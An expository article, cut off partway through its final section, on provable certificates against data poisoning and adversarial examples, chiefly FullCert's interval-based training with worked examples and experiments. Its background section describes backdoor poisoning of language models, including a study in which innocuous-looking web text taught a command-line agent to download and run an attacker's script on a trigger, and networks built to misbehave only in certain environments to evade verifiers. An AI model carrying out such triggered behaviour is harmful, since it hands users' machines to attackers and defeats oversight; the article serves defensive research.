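# Joint deterministic certificates against data poisoning and adversarial examples

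## The two attacks, the threat models and what a certificate proves

A classifier is a program trained on labelled examples to sort inputs into classes. An attacker can interfere with it before or after training. In a poisoning attack, the attacker alters some of the training examples so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. In an evasion attack, the attacker slightly alters an input to the trained model so that the model misclassifies it. The altered input is called an adversarial example. A joint certificate is a proof that a given prediction stays the same under both attacks combined, provided every change stays within limits fixed in advance.

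Most work on such proofs has dealt only with adversarial examples. Poisoning is harder to reason about because training involves the whole dataset and many passes through the model, whereas a prediction involves one input and one pass. A single altered training example can also affect every parameter. *FullCert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) presented the first method that covers both attacks, with no chance of error, for a single network trained in the ordinary way.

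### Poisoning, adversarial examples and backdoors

Adversarial examples are the more familiar problem. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, mentions altered images that made a model mistake stop signs for speed limit signs, and others that sent autonomous vehicles into oncoming lanes. People often don't notice the alterations.

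Poisoners have a wider range of aims. Some want the model to fail in general, while others want a wrong answer on a few chosen inputs and normal behaviour on the rest. In a backdoor attack, the poisoned data teach the model to link a trigger, such as a small pattern or phrase, to an output the attacker chose, and the model behaves normally until the trigger appears.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained language models from scratch on 100 billion tokens (word fragments) of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. The most effective poison was ordinary-looking prose, such as a commit message about a routine server fix that mentions that a certain kind of file path calls for a certain command. That command downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server. The researchers then turned each model into a command-line agent using only clean data.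 The backdoor survived in the largest model, which had 4 billion parameters. On 92.7% of prompts containing the trigger, at least one of 32 attempts issued the command. This measure is generous to the attacker, who needs only one success. The figure was 51.9% at 1.7 billion parameters and 13.1% at 0.6 billion. Ordinary testing would not have caught the backdoor, because without the trigger the command appeared in at most 0.06% of samples, and the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models scored 58.5% on general benchmarks against 58.3% for the clean one.

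The trigger in that experiment was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which the victim's own request supplies. This complicates the usual definition of backdoors, which Vassilev and colleagues describe as the only attacks that require control of both training and test data, because the attacker has to put the trigger into the input. Hu and colleagues also tried a trigger that the attacker inserts, a rare string planted in text that the agent reads, and it worked on only 10.5% of prompts. A certificate against that kind of trigger has to allow for a changed test input, but when the victim supplies the trigger, the input is clean and a certificate against poisoning alone would be enough for that input.

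*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, giving the larger ones proportionally more clean text. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, and 100 were not. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest. This backdoor was crude, and more useful ones may require more poisoned documents. Still, the result is a good reason to state a poisoning budget as a number of examples, because a fixed percentage makes a guarantee look stronger than it is for small datasets and weaker than it is for large ones.

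### Training and prediction as one function

A model is a formula with adjustable numbers, its parameters, written together as θ. For an input x it computes an output f(x, θ). Supervised training looks for values of θ that make the outputs agree with the labels in a training set D, and a loss function L measures the disagreement. Gradient descent starts from some initial θ₀, works out how the loss would respond to a small change in each parameter (the gradient, ∇L), moves every parameter a little way downhill, and repeats. In practice each step uses a batch, a small group of examples:

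θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − α · (average of ∇L(f(xᵢ, θₜ₋₁), yᵢ) over the examples i in batch t)

The number α is the step size, or learning rate.

The smallest case worth working through has a single weight w. The model outputs w·x and predicts "positive" if w·x is at least 0.5. It trains on one example, x = 1 with label y = 1, using the loss ½(w·x − y)². Because x = 1, the gradient is simply w − y. Start from w = 0 and take two steps of size 0.5:

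- After step 1, w = 0 − 0.5·(0 − y) = 0.5y.
- After step 2, w = 0.5y − 0.5·(0.5y − y) = 0.75y.

With y = 1, training ends at w = 0.75. A test input x then gets the output 0.75·y·x, which depends on both the training data, through y, and the test input. Training and prediction together form one function of the dataset and the test input.

The same holds for a real network, though its function is too long to write on one line. Lorenz and colleagues unroll it into a long chain of simple operations: the layers of every forward pass, the loss, the gradient calculations, the parameter updates and finally the prediction. Certifying this chain differs from certifying a finished model, where the weights are known constants and only the input is uncertain, because poisoning makes the weights uncertain too, so every layer multiplies two uncertain quantities.

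The training data alone determine the trained model only if everything else about training is fixed. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) therefore assumes that the order of the examples, the initial parameters and settings such as the learning rate and number of steps are the same with and without poisoning. Each poisoned example takes its original's place in the batch. The certificate then applies to one training run with one random seed, and a developer who retrains with another seed needs a new certificate. The framework could relax these assumptions, but this would require more computation and weaken the bounds. The attacker can change only the data but may know the seed, the data and every intermediate parameter value, so the guarantee does not depend on secrecy.

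This threat model does not fully match the web attacks described above. Someone who posts new documents adds examples rather than replacing them, which pushes later examples into different batches. A certificate that assumes a fixed order covers that attacker only if the poisoned run is compared with one in which harmless documents filled the same slots.

### What the attacker may change

A threat model is the exact set of changes that the attacker may make. A certificate covers only those changes, so the details of the threat model matter as much as the headline numbers.

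Threat models differ in how many training examples the attacker can change. Lorenz and colleagues let the attacker alter all of them, each by a tiny amount. Sosnin and colleagues cap the number at n and consider three cases, in which the attacker makes small changes to those examples, removes them, or replaces them with unrelated ones. Neither kind of limit contains the other, because the first rules out replacing an image with an unrelated one and the second rules out changing more than n images. Comparing the numbers in two such certificates therefore isn't enough to tell which is stronger.

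For small changes the threat model also has to say what "small" means, and this is the job of a norm, a way of measuring the size of a change. Three are common:

- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number. Under an ℓ∞ limit of ε every pixel of an image may change, but none by more than ε.
- The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Many slight changes and a few big ones draw on the same budget.
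- The ℓ0 "norm" is the number of entries that change, however much they change.

In an image of 28 by 28 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, making every pixel brighter by 0.1 is a change of size 0.1 in ℓ∞, 2.8 in ℓ2 and 784 in ℓ0. Turning one black pixel white is a change of size 1 in all three. An ℓ∞ limit of 0.1 therefore allows the brightening but not the white pixel, and an ℓ0 limit of 1 does the reverse. ℓ0 limits suit triggers such as a small sticker much better.

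Labels need a separate limit, which *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) writes as ν. If ν = 0, the attacker can alter only the inputs, which is a clean-label attack. If ε = 0, the attacker can alter only the labels, which in classification is a label-flipping attack. When the label is a number, ν limits how far it can move.

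The attacker may also move the test input by up to ε′, which need not equal ε. Setting ε′ to zero leaves pure poisoning, and setting the poisoning budget to zero leaves pure evasion.

In the one-weight model the attacker may move the single training label by at most 0.1, so n = 1, ε = 0 and ν = 0.1. Since w = 0.75y and y lies between 0.9 and 1.1, the weights training can end at are exactly those between 0.675 and 0.825. This range is the true reachable parameter set, meaning all the parameter values that training could end with under the allowed poisonings. Interval arithmetic, the method that takes the least computation, gives a wider range. The test point is x = 1, and the attacker may move it by up to 0.3.

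### Three guarantees

Let A be the training procedure, so that the clean model has parameters θ = A(D). Let Θ be the reachable parameter set, containing A(D′) for every dataset D′ that the attacker could make out of D. Let S(x) contain every input x′ within ε′ of x. If f now stands for the predicted class and y for the correct one, the guarantees are:

**Poisoning only:** f(x, θ′) = y for every θ′ in Θ.

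**Evasion only:** f(x′, θ) = y for every x′ in S(x).

**Joint:** f(x′, θ′) = y for every θ′ in Θ and every x′ in S(x).

The clean parameters belong to Θ and the clean input belongs to S(x), so a joint guarantee implies the two separate ones. Each guarantee has a weaker variant in which y is whatever the clean model predicts, right or wrong. Sosnin and colleagues call a prediction "certified stable" if it has this weaker guarantee and "certified correct" if it is also right.

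Although the threat model starts from a clean dataset, a developer can use a joint certificate without knowing whether the data are clean, because for small changes and replacements the limits work in both directions. If an attacker altered at most n examples of a clean dataset, then altering at most n examples of the resulting dataset restores the clean one. Likewise, a test input that has moved by at most ε′ is still within ε′ of the original. So a joint certificate computed on the data as they arrived proves that, if the attacker stayed within these limits, the clean data and the original input would have produced the same prediction.

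Exact certification is computationally hard. Even the evasion-only check on one ordinary network is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves it in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Most certifiers therefore replace Θ with a larger set that is easier to describe, then check the prediction for all parameters in that set. If the prediction holds throughout the larger set, it also holds throughout Θ. If it fails somewhere, the parameters responsible may be ones that no poisoning could produce, so the result is inconclusive. A method is sound if its certificates are always true, and complete if it finds a certificate whenever the prediction is robust.

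In the one-weight model, the lowest output at x = 1 under poisoning alone is 0.675. A method that computes a lower bound of 0.55 is sound, and it certifies the prediction because 0.55 is above the threshold of 0.5. A method that computes 0.45 is also sound, but it cannot certify the prediction, even though the prediction is safe. The gap between the computed bound and the true worst case is the method's looseness, which is 0.125 in the first case and 0.225 in the second. A missing certificate therefore does not show that an attack exists. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues avoid the gap by posing training, attack and evaluation as one exact optimization problem, which so far is practical only for very small models.

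Soundness in this sense is also deterministic, meaning that the certificate cannot be false. Many published certificates are probabilistic. They apply to models that add random noise to their inputs or train on random samples of the data, and they estimate a model's behaviour from a finite number of trials, so each certificate can be wrong with a small probability that the user sets.

Experiments are usually summarized by certified accuracy, the share of test points that the model classifies correctly and for which the method also finds a certificate. If a model gets 95 of 100 test points right and a certifier covers 70 of those 95, certified accuracy is 70%. The accuracy under the worst real attack is somewhere between 70% and 95%, and certified accuracy alone is not enough to determine where. Even if each certificate is tight, there is reason to expect more than 70% when poisoning is involved,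 because each certificate must hold for the poisoned dataset that is worst for its own test point, while a real attacker has to choose one poisoned dataset for all of them. Certifying a group of test points together can recover part of this difference, but it takes more computation.

### Why separate certificates do not add up

Proving robustness to poisoning and to adversarial examples separately does not guarantee robustness to both attacks together. The one-weight model is a counterexample.

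| Attack | Weight w | Test input x′ | Output w·x′ | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | positive |
| Poisoning only | 0.675 | 1 | 0.675 | positive |
| Evasion only | 0.75 | 0.7 | 0.525 | positive |
| Both | 0.675 | 0.7 | 0.4725 | negative |

Each row shows the worst the attacker can do. For this point, the poisoning-only and evasion-only guarantees hold, but the joint guarantee does not.

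The error comes mostly from counting the same margin twice. The clean output is 0.25 above the threshold. Poisoning can lower it by 0.075 and evasion by 0.225, so the model withstands either attack alone, but together they can lower it by more than 0.25. For a label shift of ν and an input shift of ε′, the exact condition for joint safety is (1 − ν)(1 − ε′) ≥ 2/3. An attacker limited to evasion has to move the input by more than 0.333 to change the prediction, but with a label shift of 0.1, moving it by more than about 0.259 is enough. Similarly, the model can withstand a label shift of up to 0.333 if the test input is fixed, but only about 0.048 if the input can move by 0.3.

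This suggests a repair: have each certificate report how much margin it uses, and check that the sum fits. That would work in the one-weight model, but it does not work in general. Suppose poisoning changes a weight from w to w + δ and evasion changes the input from x to x + τ. The output becomes

(w + δ)(x + τ) = w·x + δ·x + w·τ + δ·τ

A poisoning-only analysis includes the term δ·x, and an evasion-only analysis includes w·τ, but neither includes δ·τ. In the one-weight model, δ and τ are both negative, so their product is positive (0.0225) and happens to help the defender.

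Now suppose the model has a second feature that is zero in all clean inputs and has weight zero in the clean model, while the first feature still contributes 0.75. A poisoner who changes the new weight to −1 doesn't affect the output on clean inputs, because the feature is zero there. An evader who sets the feature to 0.5 doesn't affect the clean model's output, because the weight is zero. Under separate certificates, neither attack would use any margin. Together, they add −1 × 0.5 = −0.5 to the output, which lowers it from 0.75 to 0.25 and flips the prediction. This is the simplest form of backdoor, with the new feature as the trigger, and its whole effect comes from the product of the two changes, which the separate analyses leave out.

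Experiments on deep networks support this. Pang, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *A Tale of Evil Twins*, built attacks that optimize the adversarial input and the poisoned model together. They found that using one kind of manipulation significantly amplified the effect of the other, which they call "mutual reinforcement".

Papers use "backdoor robustness" for different guarantees. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy*, a 2026 paper on probabilistic certificates, uses it for the joint guarantee, which allows up to R changes to the training data and a change to the test input of up to a distance ρ. It also lists earlier work whose notion of backdoor robustness excludes joint changes. Sosnin and colleagues state that a backdoor certificate is sound only if the calculation includes both the test-time trigger and the changes to the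 training data. A poisoning-only certificate for the clean input x does not apply once the attacker adds a trigger to x.

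## FullCert: carrying intervals from the training data to the prediction

FullCert trains a network as usual, but replaces every number in the calculation with an interval that has a lower and an upper bound. Training inputs are intervals because the attacker may have changed them. The parameters start as exact numbers and become intervals at the first update. The test input is also an interval. If every output in the final interval gives the correct class, no attack within the assumed limits can change the prediction. Lorenz and colleagues presented the method at the German Conference on Pattern Recognition in September 2024, together with BoundFlow, an open-source library for the interval calculations.

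FullCert gives each operation g in the unrolled chain of training and prediction an interval version G, whose output must contain g(u) for every u in the input interval. If every operation has this property, the whole chain does too, so any number a poisoned dataset would produce at some stage lies inside the interval that FullCert computes for that stage. G's output may also include numbers that no input could produce, and this looseness causes most of FullCert's difficulties.

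### One training step in intervals

FullCert starts by replacing each feature of every training input with an interval, which puts a box around the input. For example, a pixel with brightness 0.4 becomes the interval from 0.4 − ε to 0.4 + ε. Every input gets a box because the threat model allows the attacker to alter the whole dataset. Labels stay fixed, so the certificate covers clean-label poisoning but not flipped labels.

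The forward pass multiplies the inputs by a layer's weights and adds the biases. From the second step on, inputs and weights are both intervals. For two single numbers the exact range of the product takes little work: multiply the ends in all four combinations and keep the smallest and the largest result. A matrix product would need this for every pair of entries, which rules out the fast routines that ordinary matrix multiplication relies on. FullCert therefore uses a rule from Rump's *Fast and Parallel Interval Arithmetic* (1999), which describes an interval by its center m and its radius r, the distance from the center to either end. For interval matrices A and B, the product C is centered on m_A · m_B, and its radius is

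r_C = |m_A| · r_B + r_A · |m_B| + r_A · r_B

where the bars remove the minus sign from every entry. The rule follows from multiplying out. If A deviates from its center by a and B by b, the product deviates by m_A·b + a·m_B + a·b, and r_C adds up the largest size of each term. The term a·b is the product of two changes that separate certificates for poisoning and evasion leave out.

The rule is fast, but its intervals are somewhat too wide because they are symmetric around m_A · m_B, while the exact range is usually lopsided. Rump proved that the radius is never more than 1.5 times the exact one, and that the factor is close to 1 when both intervals are narrow compared with their centers. The rule takes four ordinary matrix products. Two are for the center, to control rounding, and two are for the radius, since the first and last terms of r_C can share one product. *Efficient implementation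 of interval matrix multiplication* describes a version with nine products that lowers the worst-case factor to 1.18.

Activation functions are easier. A function that never decreases, such as ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with zero), is lowest at the lower end of the interval and highest at the upper end, so FullCert gets exact bounds by evaluating it only at those two points. The backward pass also needs the slope of ReLU, which is 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones, and the same rule works there. If a neuron's input lies between −0.2 and 0.3, its output lies between 0 and 0.3. Its slope interval runs from 0 to 1, because poisoning may have switched the neuron on or off and the gradient bounds must cover both cases.

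The loss takes more care. A network with several classes outputs a score z for each, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The probability of class c is exp(z_c) divided by the sum of exp(z_i) over all classes, and the cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability. Since z_c appears in both the numerator and the denominator, an interval calculation that bounds them separately can use a high value of z_c in one and a low value in the other. With two classes, if z_c is between 0 and 1 and the other score is fixed at 0, dividing the largest numerator by the smallest denominator gives 2.72/2 = 1.36, although a probability cannot exceed 1.

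Lorenz and colleagues avoid this by using the fact that the probability of class c rises with z_c and falls with every other score. For the upper bound, they set z_c to its highest value in both places and all other scores to their lowest. For the lower bound, they do the opposite. In the example, this gives the exact range, from 0.5 to 0.731.

FullCert also bounds the logarithm and the softmax as one function, for numerical stability. In the usual 32-bit arithmetic, exp(z) overflows when z is above 88 and rounds to zero when z is below −104, and training with bounds is especially sensitive to this. Deep learning libraries avoid the problem by subtracting the largest score from all scores before exponentiating, which leaves the softmax unchanged. FullCert needs two such offsets because the upper and lower bounds use different scores.

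These bounds are exact for each class separately, but not for all classes jointly. In the example, the two probabilities lie in [0.5, 0.731] and [0.269, 0.5], so the bounds allow the pair 0.731 and 0.5, which adds up to more than 1. This probably partly explains why Sosnin and colleagues, whose framework uses similar interval steps, report weaker guarantees for cross-entropy with many classes than for regression or two-class problems.

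The backward pass applies the chain rule to intervals. The gradient for a layer's weights is the product of the gradient arriving from the layer above and the layer's own input. Both are intervals, so Rump's rule applies again. The update then subtracts one interval from another:

Θₜ = Θₜ₋₁ − α · ∇L

After the last update, Θ is a box that contains the reachable parameter set. To certify a test input, FullCert puts a box of radius ε′ around it and runs one more forward pass with the interval parameters. It certifies the prediction if the lowest possible score of the correct class exceeds the highest possible score of every other class. A developer can run this check on each input as it arrives, or on a whole test set to measure how robust the model is.

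### The one-weight model in intervals

In the one-weight model, the attacker changes the label instead of the input, but the arithmetic is the same. The label y lies in the interval [0.9, 1.1], the weight w starts at exactly 0, the step size is 0.5, and the gradient is w − y.

- Step 1: the gradient is 0 − [0.9, 1.1] = [−1.1, −0.9]. Subtracting half of it from 0 puts w in [0.45, 0.55].
- Step 2: the gradient is [0.45, 0.55] − [0.9, 1.1] = [−0.65, −0.35]. Subtracting half of it from [0.45, 0.55] puts w in [0.625, 0.875].

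The interval after step 1 is exact. The interval after step 2 has a radius of 0.125, but the true range, 0.675 to 0.825, has a radius of 0.075. The interval's lower end, 0.625, can't be reached because the old weight would have to be 0.45 in the term the update carries over and 0.55 in the gradient, and no single label produces both values.

Now suppose the attacker can move the test input x = 1 by up to 0.25. (At 0.3, the shift used earlier, the prediction is not robust.) The true worst case is 0.675 × 0.75 = 0.506, which is above the threshold of 0.5, so the prediction is robust. Multiplying the intervals [0.625, 0.875] and [0.75, 1.25] exactly gives a lower limit of 0.469, which is too low to certify the prediction. Rump's rule gives an interval with center 0.75 and radius 0.75 × 0.25 + 0.125 × 1 + 0.125 × 0.25 = 0.344, so its lower limit is 0.406. This interval is 10% wider than the exact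 one, which has a radius of 0.3125, and all of the extra width is at the lower end.

The unpoisoned model withstands a test shift of up to 0.333, and the model under poisoning withstands up to 0.259. Exact interval products certify shifts up to 0.2, and Rump's rule certifies up to 0.143. Poisoning itself therefore accounts for a little more than half of the drop from 0.333 to 0.2, and loose interval bounds account for the rest.

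### Why the intervals keep growing

More training makes the looseness worse. The gradient w − y has radius r + 0.1, where r is the radius of the weight, and the update adds half of that to r. The interval radius therefore follows

r → r + 0.5·(r + 0.1) = 1.5r + 0.05

which grows without limit. The true weight follows w → 0.5w + 0.5y, which pulls it toward the label, and the radius of its range tends to 0.1.

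| Step | Interval for w | Radius | True range of w | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.450 to 0.550 | 0.050 | 0.450 to 0.550 | 0.050 |
| 2 | 0.625 to 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.675 to 0.825 | 0.075 |
| 3 | 0.638 to 1.113 | 0.238 | 0.788 to 0.963 | 0.088 |
| 5 | 0.309 to 1.628 | 0.659 | 0.872 to 1.066 | 0.097 |
| 10 | −4.67 to 6.67 | 5.67 | 0.899 to 1.099 | 0.100 |

By step 5 the interval cannot certify even the unaltered input x = 1, although the true weight has moved further from the threshold. Stopping at a different step does not give a joint certificate either, because the lower limit on w peaks at 0.638 after step 3, and 0.638 × 0.75 = 0.478 is still below the threshold. A smaller poisoning budget only delays the problem. For a label shift of ν, the radius after t steps is ν(1.5ᵗ − 1), so cutting the budget to a tenth allows fewer than six extra steps before the interval reaches the same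 radius.

In this model the cause is how the update is written. The weight appears twice in w − 0.5(w − y), and interval subtraction treats the two appearances as unrelated. Written as 0.5w + 0.5y, the same update contains w once, and interval arithmetic gives the true range at every step.

A network's update can't be rewritten so simply, and rewriting is not always enough when there are several weights. *Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect (2022)* studies iterations of the form x → Ax + b, where x is a vector and A a matrix. In ordinary arithmetic, these converge if the spectral radius of A, its long-run stretching factor per step, is below 1. In interval arithmetic they may diverge, in particular if the spectral radius exceeds 1 when the entries of A are replaced by their absolute values. For example, a map that rotates the plane by 45 degrees and shrinks it by a tenth moves every point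 toward the center. But interval arithmetic encloses the tilted square in an upright box, which has to be 1.41 times as wide as the square, so the box grows by a factor of 1.27 at each step.

Numerical analysts call this the wrapping effect. *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again (2024)* describes it in ordinarily trained networks, where the intervals widen exponentially with the number of layers. FullCert propagates intervals through all the layers twice, forward and backward, at every training step.

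### The convergence analysis

Lorenz and colleagues study when training with intervals converges. Gradient descent has no general convergence proof for neural networks, so they analyze a simpler case in which the loss is convex with a single optimum, gradients are bounded, the learning rate shrinks, and each step uses the gradient over the full dataset.

FullCert first considers a hypothetical certifier with no looseness. Its training converges exactly when ordinary gradient descent converges on every dataset the attacker could produce. In the one-weight model, training converges for every label between 0.9 and 1.1, so the exact range also converges, and the growth in the table comes entirely from looseness.

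For real intervals they adapt a standard argument by Léon Bottou, which tracks the squared distance to the optimum θ*, hₜ = (θₜ − θ*)². One update changes it by

hₜ₊₁ − hₜ = −2α(θₜ − θ*)·∇L(θₜ) + α²(∇L(θₜ))²

The last term stays small if the gradients are bounded and α shrinks. For single parameter values, the gradient points away from the optimum and so has the same sign as θₜ − θ*. This makes the first term negative, so the distance to the optimum falls. When θₜ and θ* are intervals, the product of the gradient and θₜ − θ* is certain to be positive only while the two intervals do not overlap.

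In the one-weight model the optimum is the label, so its interval is [0.9, 1.1]. The weight's interval first overlaps this one after the third step, when w − y ranges from −0.463 to 0.213. In this model w − y is both the distance to the optimum and the gradient, so the true product of the two is a square and cannot be negative. Interval multiplication treats them as independent, so it allows one to be positive while the other is negative.

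Lorenz and colleagues conclude that training starts to diverge once the parameter interval contains the optimum, but they show only that the usual convergence proof stops working there. *MIBP-Cert*, the follow-up paper by Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2024), says only that the condition "may fail". The other problem they identify arises even when the interval does not contain the optimum. In interval arithmetic, the radius of a − b is the radius of a plus the radius of b, so subtracting the gradient step never narrows the parameter intervals. In the one-weight model, this makes the radius grow 2.5-fold from step 1 to step 2, well before the weight's interval reaches the optimum.

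A shrinking learning rate does not necessarily keep the interval bounded. In the one-weight model with step sizes αₜ, the interval radius is 0.1 · ∏(1 + αₜ) − 0.1. The product stays finite only if the step sizes have a finite sum, but the standard convergence proofs require an infinite sum so that training can reach the optimum from any starting point.

Lorenz and colleagues conclude that fewer steps give tighter bounds and that small step sizes help because the parameter intervals approach the optimum without containing it too early. These conclusions conflict, since smaller steps mean more of them. In the one-weight model, the number of steps matters more. A single step of size 0.75 takes w to the same clean value, 0.75, and gives the exact range, with a radius of 0.075. Thirteen steps of size 0.1 take w to about the same value, but with a radius of 0.245.

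### Experiments

The experiments use two small tasks. Two-Moons is an artificial dataset of points in the plane that form two interleaving half circles, one for each class. MNIST 1/7 consists of the MNIST images of handwritten 1s and 7s. The default model is a simple three-layer network, trained in batches of 100 for at most 100 passes through the data. Two-Moons has 1,000 training points, so training on it takes at most 1,000 updates.

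The main runs set ε and ε′ to the same value, 10⁻³ for Two-Moons and 10⁻⁴ for MNIST 1/7. Training from scratch gave a certified accuracy of 75% on Two-Moons and 60% on MNIST 1/7. Guessing would get about 50% right on either task but would come with no proof, so these results show that the method works. The method is still far from practical use, since an ordinary classifier can easily tell a 1 from a 7.

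The radii are tiny. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, an 8-bit image stores it in steps of about 0.0039, 39 times the MNIST radius. The box around a training image therefore contains no other 8-bit image, so an attacker who has to submit 8-bit images could not use this budget.

Lorenz and colleagues also tested the effect of a better starting point. They trained models in the ordinary way on 100 clean examples, stopped at various levels of accuracy, and continued with certified training on the perturbed dataset. Models that started closer to the final optimum reached higher certified accuracy, which fits the convergence analysis because they need less interval training. But as the starting accuracy rose, the final certified accuracy approached what pretraining alone had reached, so the poisonable data added less and less. The guarantee also now assumes that the attacker cannot alter the 100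 clean examples.

The appendix varies one setting at a time, using two-layer networks on Two-Moons without pretraining. The perturbation radius mattered most:

| ε | Certified accuracy (10 seeds) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 83.9% | 3.6 |
| 0.001 | 82.2% | 4.4 |
| 0.01 | 71.5% | 11.2 |
| 0.1 | 36.7% | 14.8 |

At the large radii, training failed to converge from some random starting points, which explains the lower averages and wider spread. Lorenz and colleagues think one of the effects from their convergence analysis is the likely cause.

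The other settings had smaller effects. At ε = 0.01, raising the learning rate from 0.01 to 1 moved certified accuracy from 71% to 75%, and at a rate of 10 it was 72%. Lorenz and colleagues attribute the gain to faster convergence, which leaves fewer steps for looseness to build up. This explanation agrees with the one-weight model but goes against their advice to use small steps. Batches of 50 and 100 examples gave 72.5%, and batches of 500 and 1,000 gave 70.5%. Networks with 10, 20, 30 and 40 neurons per layer reached 71.5%, 72.5%, 79% and 63%. The paper's explanation, that added capacity helps until looseness outweighs the gain, is plausible. However, the tables for these three settings report no spread, and the standard deviation between seeds at this radius was 11.2 points, so the differences of a few points are probably noise, though the drop from 79% to 63% may be real.

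None of these experiments shows how much certified accuracy a model with a poisoning guarantee loses when the test-time box is added, because none holds one radius fixed at a stated value while changing the other. The main runs use equal radii for training and test inputs. The appendix varies ε without mentioning ε′, so it is unclear whether the table describes joint certificates. The MIBP-Cert paper reuses three of the four scores in a comparison of poisoning-only certificates, which suggests that ε′ was zero. Lorenz and colleagues also plot FullCert next to BagFlip, a randomized method, but the two cover different kinds of change, so their scores are not comparable.

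FullCert is slower than ordinary training by a constant factor. On Two-Moons, 100 passes through the data took 7.6 seconds with BoundFlow and 0.5 seconds with ordinary training in PyTorch. On MNIST 1/7, one pass took 2 seconds against 0.38. BoundFlow can use PyTorch's basic vector operations, but it has to implement its own layers and gradients because PyTorch's automatic gradient calculation works only on ordinary numbers, not intervals. Much of the slowdown probably comes from the implementation, since Sosnin and colleagues report that interval bounds typically increase training time by less than a factor of two in theirs.

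Lorenz and colleagues name loose bounds, rather than speed, as the main limit on FullCert. They attribute the small radii to this looseness and suggest making the bounds more precise. They also point to the threat model, which gives the attacker control of every training input. They expect tighter guarantees if the attacker controls only part of the data, or if the training algorithm is less sensitive to changes in the data.

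### Rounding errors

The soundness proof assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. Lorenz and colleagues acknowledge that PyTorch does not support sound floating-point arithmetic and that their implementation may therefore be imprecise. They believe the effect is negligible in practice and note that earlier certifiers have the same limitation.

Part of the problem is that rounding in the certifier's own calculation can make an interval slightly too narrow. Rump's method prevents this by calculating the center of a product once rounding down and once rounding up, then rounding the radius up, so that the computed interval always contains the exact one.

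The certified model also runs in rounded arithmetic, which is harder to handle. As Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) note in *No Soundness in the Real World*, the result of a sum depends on the order of the additions. In double precision, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, whereas 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Parallel hardware may add in a different order each time. The paper proves that bounds that are correct for the exact network can fail to contain the deployed network's output, even when the certifier rounds its intervals outward, unless the certifier follows an order of additions that produces the extreme result. It also presents networks that detect features of their environment, such as the precision or the order of operations, and misbehave only in certain environments. None of the verifiers tested caught this.

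Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, investigated how much this matters for ordinary models, using an evasion-only certifier that itself computes in exact arithmetic. For three image classifiers running in 32-bit arithmetic, Murray found false certificates only at radii between about 4×10⁻⁸ and 2×10⁻⁶ in straight-line distance. A search of the certified test images found none at the radii normally used for these models, between 0.141 and 0.3.

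Murray then altered the weights to add one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtract its contribution in the output layer. This changes almost nothing in exact arithmetic, but it makes the rounding errors about a million times larger. The altered MNIST model still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, against 98.40% before, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000. At least 24 of those certificates were false. For the altered model on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small color photographs, at least 370 were false, or 7.9% of those issued.

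FullCert's radii, 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³ for each feature, are well above the sizes at which Murray found errors in ordinary models, which supports the view that rounding rarely matters. But Murray examined a single forward pass, while FullCert covers hundreds or thousands of updates, and the rounding error in each one carries over into the next. A poisoner who can only change training inputs by 10⁻⁴ has no obvious way to plant biases of around a million, but someone who supplies the starting parameters could do it easily, and FullCert takes those parameters as given.

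## Abstract Gradient Training: limiting how many examples are poisoned

FullCert assumes that the attacker may have altered every training example by a tiny amount. A real poisoner more often controls a small share of the data and can change that share a lot. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) presented a method for this case, Abstract Gradient Training (AGT), in the same year as FullCert. Like FullCert, AGT carries intervals through every training step, but it accounts for how many examples the attacker can alter, so a few bad examples in a large batch widen the intervals only a little. Sosnin and colleagues later extended AGT with tighter bounds that take longer to compute (*Journal of Machine Learning Research*, 2026).

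### Two attackers and a budget per batch

AGT covers two kinds of poisoner. The bounded attacker changes up to n examples, moving each input by at most ε and each label by at most ν. The unbounded attacker replaces up to n examples with arbitrary ones. The extended version also covers removing examples without replacing them, which is useful for unlearning, where a developer wants to know whether a prediction would change if some people's data were deleted.

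The budget n applies to each batch, not to the whole dataset. In one experiment, training makes a single pass over 2,049,280 examples in batches of 10,000, which takes about 205 steps. A certificate for n = 100 covers an attacker who changes up to 100 examples in every batch, around 20,500 in all, or 1% of the data. But an attacker who knows the order of the data could put 101 bad examples into a single batch, and the certificate would not apply. Against such an attacker, the budget is therefore only 100 examples out of about two million. Sosnin and colleagues point out that if the attacker doesn't know the order and the poisoned examples land in batches at random, a statistical argument gives a larger budget for the whole dataset, but the guarantee is then probabilistic.

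The bounds also allow the attacker to change the poisoning at every step. If training uses an example twice, the bounds allow it to be too bright the first time and too dark the second, which is impossible with a fixed poisoned dataset.

The interval version of AGT encloses the allowed changes in a box, whatever the norm. For an ℓ∞ limit, the box matches the allowed changes exactly. For an ℓ2 limit of ε on an image of 784 pixels, the corners of the box are 28ε from its center, so the certificate also covers many changes the attacker cannot make.

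### One training step

AGT keeps the ordinary parameters θ and, next to them, a lower and an upper limit for each parameter. All three are equal at the start. For each batch of b examples it then does the following:

1. It computes the average gradient on the data as they are and updates θ in the usual way. This gives the model that the developer will use.
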